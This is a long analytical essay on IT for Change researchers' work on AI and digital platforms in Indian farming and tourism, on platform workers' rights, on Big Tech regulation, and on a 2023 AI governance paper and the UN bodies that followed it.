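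Of the four startups at the bottom of the table, only Fasal worked mainly on the farm. The founders and experts attributed this partly to India's small, scattered farms, which take many salespeople to reach. Ram Dhulipala of ICRISAT, an international crop research institute, also said farmers "are never going to pay a fee" for advice. Unlike a startup that sells only advice, a large e-commerce company can earn money from advice without charging a separate fee. For example, it might sell a farmer 100 rupees' worth of seed for 80 and take a small commission for advice out of the saving.

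Fasal installs sensors that take regular readings of growing conditions and send them over a network. Its software analyses the readings and lets the farmer monitor conditions in real time. If the ground is drying out, for example, she can water it that day instead of waiting for the usual day. Farmers co-own the data and receive a share of any money Fasal makes from it. Gurumurthy and Bharthur recommend this arrangement as a model for others, but they do not give the size of the share or say whether any farmer had yet been paid.

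Cost was a more immediate problem. Fasal's founder, Shailendra Tiwari, wanted to charge 90 rupees but said taxes forced him to charge 140. Ninety rupees was a little over a dollar, so this was probably a recurring fee and not the price of the equipment. Gurumurthy and Bharthur mention an import duty on such devices, which until recently was 30%. A 30% duty on 90 rupees would raise the price to only 117, so other taxes or costs must explain the rest. The example is a problem for anyone who wants to use trade barriers to build up local technology, because here a barrier made a local company's service too expensive for some farmers. Gurumurthy and Bharthur propose making more of the hardware in India, which could help in the long run but would not have lowered Tiwari's prices that year.

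UPL's pest warnings work in a similar way, but the company making the prediction also sells the pesticide. A farmer who gets a call about a likely attack has to decide whether to spray without being able to check the model. An official at the Department of Biotechnology, which leads FarmerZone, warned Gurumurthy and Bharthur that without accountability, companies might design AI models to promote their own products. The two researchers offer no evidence that UPL did so, and an accurate warning could save a crop. But the conflict of interest is clear and is a good reason for the public audits they propose for AI in public-private projects.

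Gurumurthy and Bharthur cite government and survey figures on small farmers' situation. The average farmer earned 77,976 rupees a year, and 76% of farmers in one survey wanted to give up farming. These figures help explain why a small fee matters so much, but they are not evidence about AI. The two list no farmers among the people they interviewed for the report.

Their Indian study for the platform project is better on this point because they did speak to farmers. In *Platform Planet*, Gurumurthy and colleagues report that farmers gained from working with both Ekgaon and Ninjacart, a company that connects fruit and vegetable growers with city grocers. Ekgaon, in a cautious tradition of social enterprise, avoids venture capital, and the shareholders in its producer companies hold equal shares so that richer farmers cannot take over. Ninjacart is a conventional startup that raised 100 million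 dollars from Tiger Global in one round. Farmers benefited from both, which suggests that ownership does not determine whether they gain, at least at first. The state-run e-NAM had mixed results, partly because traders were reluctant to use it. Its online auctions also did not replace the credit, storage and transport that traders had provided to farmers.

The main risk Gurumurthy and Bharthur identify is that early gains give way to dependence. A company that supplies the seed, gives the advice and buys the crop can eventually dictate how a farmer works. They expect that companies such as Walmart and Bayer can afford to do this and that startups cannot. They also worry that automated credit scores will exclude poor farmers and that companies will patent local knowledge about seeds. Their account of the effect on small farms relies largely on Kartini Samon of GRAIN, a non-profit that supports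 small farmers. Samon described retailers elsewhere in Asia gaining control of whole supply chains. The fear is plausible, but in 2019 it was a forecast about India.

They argue that market reform affects who holds data on farm sales. India was encouraging companies to buy directly from farmers instead of through regulated wholesale markets. Whatever its effect on prices, this takes sales out of the markets to which e-NAM belongs, so the record of what farmers sell passes from the state to companies. Good public data was already scarce. Dhulipala said government figures were mostly aggregates, while a farmer's problems are local, and Intello Labs had to send people to markets to photograph produce.

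Gurumurthy and Bharthur therefore recommend public investment in farm data, cheap sensor kits for farmers and a common repository in which farmers have clear rights over what they contribute. They want private companies to share data, and the state to establish its ownership of data, source code and algorithms in any partnership. They also recommend support for public universities, farmers' companies and small firms to develop local tools. Opening up public data for startups is in some tension with the warning in *Platform Planet* that big companies will benefit most from it. The conditions on access therefore matter more than the amount of data released, and the agriculture report is vague about them.

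Telangana, in southern India, has since tried something close to their public data infrastructure. The state government created an agricultural data exchange and a framework for managing the data. It also worked with the World Economic Forum on Saagu Baagu, a project for over 7,000 chilli farmers, which the charity Digital Green ran with support from the Gates Foundation. According to the Forum's *AI for agriculture*, yields per acre rose by 21% and prices by 8%, while pesticide use fell by 9% and fertiliser use by 5%. Farmers earned over 66,000 rupees (about 800 dollars) more per acre in each crop cycle, which the Forum says roughly doubled their income. In October 2023 the state began expanding the project towards 500,000 farmers and five crops.

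The yield and price gains together would raise sales by about 31%, which is compatible with income doubling if costs had previously taken about 70% of sales. But the World Economic Forum was reporting on its own project, and it does not compare the farmers with similar ones outside the project, who may also have had a good year, or separate the effect of AI from that of other help. The results are an encouraging sign that digital advice can raise a small farmer's income, which Gurumurthy and Bharthur never denied. The Forum does not address their main concern, which was who owns the farmers' data, who may buy it and whether farmers receive a share.

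### Booking platforms and Indian tourism

In *Techno-disruptions and Travel*, IT for Change also studied platforms in Indian tourism for the German Protestant charity Bread for the World. Bharthur discussed the research with Lea Thin, a geographer and journalist in Berlin, in an interview for the charity's Tourism Watch service. IT for Change's *Booking Platforms Disrupt Tourism Value Chains in India* gives highlights of the interview, one of the few places where Bharthur speaks without a co-author. The highlights do not explain how the researchers chose businesses, so it is hard to tell how widely the findings apply. IT for Change gives no publication date for the study.

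Bharthur said the platforms had gained the most. They use venture capital to fund discounts, which attract customers but reduce the margins of small businesses and mid-range budget hotels. Small adventure tour companies had also lost heavily. Many work in the mountains, where internet connections are poor, so they are harder to find online and slower to answer than a platform. She thought older companies with loyal customers could manage without a platform, and that some new companies with a niche service were doing well through social media.

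The Indonesian study in *Platform Planet* describes how a business can become dependent on a platform. When Booking.com arrived, it sent people to photograph homestays and sign them up, and the owners initially did well. As more properties joined, each came to rely on the company's ranking algorithm for guests. Gurumurthy and colleagues also report that over 70% of places to stay in the city of Yogyakarta were on TripAdvisor. Once most of its competitors are listed, a business can need a listing too.

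Bharthur proposed that platforms share their data on visitors with local agencies and small businesses, and that local data trusts, which manage data on behalf of a group, help those businesses compete. She also wanted platforms to show travellers how well a hotel pays and treats its staff, alongside ratings for location and cleanliness. Better data could help a hotel plan for busy weeks or decide where to advertise, but it would do less for a trekking guide whose connection fails before he can answer a booking request. Bharthur had studied unreliable internet connections in her dissertation.

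## Writing on workers, Big Tech and AI governance, 2021 to 2024

Bharthur's research on platforms had mostly been about the small businesses and farmers who depend on them. From 2021 she wrote more about the people who work through platforms, the power of the largest technology companies and, after ChatGPT came out, the governance of AI. Most of these texts are short essays, and IT for Change published most of them in Bot Populi, the online magazine she managed.

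### Bot Populi and DataSyn

Bot Populi, which IT for Change describes as an "alternative media platform", covers labour in the digital economy, corporate power, feminism online and AI policy, and has a podcast on feminist ideas for social media. Outside contributors write many of the articles. In the year to March 2023 their subjects included smart cities, cryptocurrency in Africa and the human labour behind automation, according to IT for Change's *Full List of Publications* (2023).

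Bharthur coordinated DataSyn, a monthly newsletter on Big Tech. Its team also contributed pieces to the magazine, including a July 2022 interview with the geographer Alistair Fraser on "data grabs". IT for Change does not say which articles she commissioned or edited for either outlet.

Bharthur's four co-written essays on Bot Populi are all from 2022, though her author page there gives only the day and month. IT for Change dates the essay on platform regulation to August 2022 and "Dismantling Digital Enclosures" to November 2022. The essay on workers refers to May Day 2022 as upcoming. The author page lists essays from newest to oldest, and the one on Twitter appears between the essay on workers and the August essay.

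### Workers' rights

Bharthur and Sreyan Chatterjee wrote "Glass Half-full?" for Bot Populi in April 2022, drawing on podcast interviews with activists, experts and scholars. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, which had also commissioned the agriculture report, supported the podcast.

Bharthur and Chatterjee argue that large platforms dominate mainly because they avoid employing the people who do the work. This is misclassification if the company still controls those people as an employer would. A delivery app, for instance, may set a rider's pay, rank her and stop sending her orders, but if she is legally self-employed, it usually owes her no minimum wage or sick pay. Bharthur and Chatterjee want platforms to accept an employer's responsibilities, and they welcome court rulings against Uber in Britain and the Netherlands. They write that these rulings ended misclassification, which overstates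 the British ruling. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Uber's drivers were "workers", an intermediate category in British law that brings a minimum wage and paid holiday but not an employee's protection against unfair dismissal.

A company can also change the job to fit how it classifies its workers. In 2020 Uber let drivers in California see a passenger's destination in advance and refuse the ride without penalty. Bharthur and Chatterjee describe this as a way of making drivers look independent, and it probably was. But an Indian drivers' federation that they cite with approval was campaigning for much the same thing, the right to know the drop-off point of each job. The prospect of a new law had led Uber to make a real improvement for Californian drivers, though the company could later withdraw it.

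Bharthur and Chatterjee are less hopeful about laws in a single country, because a platform can leave. When Spain required delivery companies to employ their riders, Deliveroo pulled out and many riders lost their work. This example is weak because Spain accounted for under 2% of Deliveroo's orders by value, so the company lost little business by leaving. The market leader, Glovo, stayed, resisted the law for years and announced in December 2024 that it would employ its riders. A government has more power than the essay suggests if companies want its market, although a small, poor country may well be in the position the essay describes.

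Reclassification also does little for people who have never had a formal employer, as is common in the Global South, so Bharthur and Chatterjee want social protection to cover informal workers too. They take seriously the reasons people choose platform work, which for many women in India include slightly better pay than the alternatives, payment into a bank account, a recognised identity, and some relief from caste and gender discrimination.

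They support rights over data partly because the company knows far more than the worker. The platform sees every driver's fares, but a driver who sees only her own can't tell whether a bad week was bad luck or a cut in rates. Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation, helps workers request their personal records under data protection law and pools the results, which may reveal changes that no single driver could prove.

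Bharthur and Chatterjee also argue that workers help to create digital intelligence and deserve a share of its value. Each trip improves the platform's predictions of demand, but the driver receives only the fare. They do not say how to calculate the driver's share, which would be hard because the data from one trip is worth almost nothing without the data from millions of others. A right to see the records is much easier to put into law.

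They doubt that companies could ever fully explain their algorithms, because many models are probabilistic and reconstructing a decision takes far longer than making it. This concedes too much to the companies, because a driver disputing her pay needs to know the distance, the rate and the reason for any deduction, and the platform can record all of these at the time.

In the long run, Bharthur and Chatterjee put more hope in platforms that workers own, such as CoopCycle, a federation of bicycle delivery cooperatives. They acknowledge that cooperatives struggle to compete with companies that can afford to lose money for years, and they want governments to help with finance and technology.

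IT for Change's list of Bharthur's work has another 2022 entry on work and workers' rights, which begins with the spread of non-standard employment as platforms and AI change the economy. The organisation published two papers on workers' data rights that year but credits both to other people, including Chatterjee, so it is unclear which text the entry refers to and what she contributed.

### Big Tech

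In Bot Populi's *The Big Wave of Platform Regulation is Here* (2022), Bharthur and Shreeja Sen argue that governments acted too late because policymakers hoped for quick growth and painless solutions to development problems, and technology companies presented themselves as intermediaries that needed no regulation. They add that when the harms became obvious, regulators mostly imposed fines, which the companies treated as a cost of doing business.

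Bharthur and Sen's main example is Amazon. They repeat the complaint in *Platform Planet* that it uses sellers' data to compete with them, and add that sellers who want to join its Prime programme must pay for its warehousing and delivery service. They cite an estimate that these fees came to almost 57 billion dollars in 2021 and write that the fees had overtaken the revenue of Amazon's cloud business, but that business took in about 62 billion that year. Amazon's revenue from all its services to sellers was well above that, at about 103 billion. The error does not affect their point that a seller who needs Amazon's customers has little choice about paying.

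They also cite a Standard and Poor's index on which concentration among technology companies was near its highest since the 1990s. The index compares companies' stock-market values, which show that a few companies had become enormous but give little indication of whether customers could go elsewhere. The Amazon example is therefore better evidence of market power.

Bharthur and Sen considered the new laws of 2022 inadequate. They returned to the question that November with Amay Korjan in *Dismantling Digital Enclosures* (Bot Populi, 2022), which summarises *State of Big Tech*, a collection of essays and interviews that IT for Change had commissioned. Enclosure, originally the fencing off of common land, here means a company taking private control of data, research or public services that many people could otherwise share.

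Most of the arguments in the summary come from the contributors. Wayne Holmes, who studies education, points out that school software records what a child does on a screen but not the book she reads afterwards, so a government may think it has complete data when it doesn't. Stefano Bocconi, who worked on a European project called DECODE, recalls that Facebook hired the project's entire cryptography team to work on a digital currency, a good example of how a large company can legally end a public alternative.

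Bharthur, Korjan and Sen conclude that competition law is necessary but not enough. They argue that even the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, addresses the size of American companies and leaves much of the system unchanged. The contributor Deborah James warns that some newer American proposals might also conflict with the trade rules then under negotiation. Bharthur, Korjan and Sen want governments to support public and cooperative services as well. They admire Maricá, a Brazilian city whose community bank issues a digital currency, pays residents a basic income in it and returns its profits to local projects. But Maricá receives large oil royalties, and few poor cities could afford to copy it.

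### Public debate online

Some of Bharthur's essays deal with who controls public debate. In 2021 she and Ankita Aggarwal published "Reclaiming a Feminist Digital Public Sphere from the Margins" in *Media Development*, the journal of WACC, a Christian organisation that campaigns for communication rights. The public sphere is the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's term for the space where citizens discuss matters of common concern. Feminist critics have long objected that the space he described was mostly open to men with property. The essay discusses the online successor to that space and appeared in an issue on making the public sphere more democratic.

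In April 2022, Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter. Bharthur and Sen responded a month later, before the sale closed, with "Great Men Simply Know Better". In the subtitle, they call the takeover evidence of one of Big Tech's most harmful traits, and the title suggests that they meant faith in the superior judgement of powerful men. Bharthur wrote "The Year Big Tech Came for Democracy" alone. It is dated December 2024 in IT for Change's *Full List of Publications*. Bot Populi published it alongside articles on information integrity, the UN's term for keeping public information accurate and trustworthy.

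### The 2023 paper on AI governance

On 28 June 2023 IT for Change and the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, held a roundtable on AI in Amsterdam and online. Gurumurthy and Bharthur (2023) summarised and extended the discussion in *Reframing AI Governance through a Political Economy Lens*, which they submitted to the UN technology envoy's office. The office had asked for contributions before the first meeting of an advisory body on AI.

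*Media Development* reprinted the AI paper in January 2024, in an issue called "Towards Democratic Governance of Digital Society". A later publication list gives that title as a research paper by Gurumurthy, Chami and Bharthur, but IT for Change's *Towards Democratic Governance of Digital Society* (2024) identifies it as the journal issue and the AI paper as Bharthur's contribution. None of the other articles WACC lists in the issue are by Bharthur.

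A political economy lens means asking who owns and controls a technology and its inputs, and who gains or loses by it. Gurumurthy and Bharthur argue that a few American and Chinese companies control most of the computing power, data and money for AI. A startup in Nairobi that built an app for farmers on an American company's model, for example, would have to pay that company and depend on its terms. Countries in the Global South also rely on foreign investment and skills, and trade rules on data limit what their governments can do about this dependence.

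Gurumurthy and Bharthur think open-source AI does not solve this, because its developers need large companies' money or computers. Their three examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability. Stability released its models, but the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic were not open source in 2023, so those two examples are mistaken. All three companies relied on bigger ones, so the examples still support their point about dependence.

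In the paper, Gurumurthy and Bharthur are also sceptical of "responsible AI", a set of principles that the OECD and many companies promote. An audit can find a faulty component, but it may not reveal who decided to use the system, for what purpose, and who loses as a result. They also object to treating AI as so new that existing law does not apply. If a bank's software refuses loans to women, for example, discrimination law already covers it. Mueller (2024), in *Rethinking AI Governance*, goes further and rejects "AI" as a useful name for what governments should regulate, because he sees only a global system of computers, networks, data and software. Gurumurthy and Bharthur, by contrast, propose several institutions specifically for AI.

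Their example of a large-scale failure is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It shows the need for accountability but is a poor basis for rules on advanced models, because the software mainly averaged people's annual income across the year. They call environmental damage the biggest threat from AI's current course, and cite a comparison between the water used to train GPT-3 and the amount needed to fill a nuclear reactor's cooling tower. The usual estimate of the water used on site is about 700,000 litres, less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool. That is far too little to support their ranking, though electricity use would make a stronger case.

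Gurumurthy and Bharthur make more than twenty proposals. The most concrete include:

| Problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Companies disclose little about their systems | Regular audits in a public database, including serious failures and the remedies |
| Officials accept a machine's conclusion unchecked | Systems that flag the relevant evidence, and a duty on officials to record their reasons |
| Regulators act after the harm | Assessments of the effect on rights before anyone builds a model |
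| Blame falls on frontline workers | A duty of care on the most powerful company or body involved |
| The public has no say in where AI is used | Independent national bodies to judge whether each use is necessary |
| A few companies dominate research | A global centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and aid money for AI research in developing countries |
| Companies profit from public data | Limits on the purpose and length of access, and a duty to contribute to the common pool |

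The duty to record reasons would help someone like Dhapu Devi, the pensioner in Rajasthan whom the records listed as dead. An official would have to look at the evidence before stopping her payments and write down why it was convincing. An overworked official could paste the same sentence into every file, so the duty also needs an appeal process.

Gurumurthy and Bharthur also want collective rights alongside individual ones. A company could train a model on a farming community's knowledge of seeds without using any farmer's personal data, and privacy law would then give nobody grounds to object. A collective right could give the community grounds, but the paper does not settle who would speak for it.

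Some of the proposals could hurt the small developers they are meant to help. Gurumurthy and Bharthur object that rules written for the most capable models burden all developers, yet they ask for rights assessments before anyone builds a model. They also want collective licences and tighter limits on the use of copyrighted training data. Google can afford lawyers and licences more easily than a university in Bengaluru. Exemptions for small and public developers would fix much of this problem.

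### Catastrophic risk and a pause

The paper discusses unreliable models, misuse, disinformation, military AI and failures that spread from one system to another, but not humans losing control of AI or AI causing human extinction. IT for Change and the Transnational Institute are more direct in the roundtable's background note, which has no named authors. They warn that fears about future AI "must not distract" from existing power structures, and call demands for a pause in development "not useful".

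The best-known demand of that kind was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in March 2023. It called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signatories, who included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, feared that companies were racing to build minds that could eventually outsmart and replace people, and that nobody, not even the developers, could reliably understand or control these systems.

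Gurumurthy and Bharthur regard talk of AI's "unknowability" as a way to avoid regulation. The letter is right that developers still cannot fully explain or reliably control their models. But Gurumurthy and Bharthur are right about the law, because a company's failure to understand its product is a reason to hold it responsible. The two positions are compatible on this point, and both sides want audits and public funding. The letter also asked for liability for harm and objected to leaving decisions about AI to unelected technology leaders.

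Gurumurthy and Bharthur want many more countries and communities to be able to build AI. People who fear an AI catastrophe will worry that this gives more people the means to cause one, at least with the most capable models. Models for an Indian language or a local crop are much less worrying, and a common pool could include them while restricting access to the most dangerous systems. In the paper, Gurumurthy and Bharthur mention AI's military uses but do not say what a global centre should refuse to share.

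The background note also dismisses a pause too quickly. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have restrained the richest companies and left everyone else free to catch up. It would not have changed who owned the computers, but it would have given governments more time to create the institutions that Gurumurthy and Bharthur wanted. If AI did cause a catastrophe, people in poor countries would suffer from decisions they had almost no part in, which is a political economy argument for taking the risk seriously.

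### What the UN set up

The UN's advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its recommendations included a global fund for AI and a network to build expertise, both fairly close to the public financing that Gurumurthy and Bharthur had proposed. That month, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular international discussion of AI. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, as the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

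The panel and the dialogue give developing countries a place in the discussion, as Gurumurthy and Bharthur wanted. But the panel assesses evidence without prescribing policy, and the dialogue cannot force companies to open their records or share their data. Neither is a research centre like CERN, and neither changes intellectual property law.

In its annual report, *Thematic Highlights*, IT for Change says it influenced AI governance at the UN and cites two later submissions to the advisory body, on intellectual property and gender equality. The submissions show only that it took part, as many other groups did. Its staff were unhappy with the direction of the talks. In August 2024, a month before states adopted the compact, Gurumurthy and Chami published an article whose title asked whether the compact was sliding back to a "Failed Free-market Playbook".
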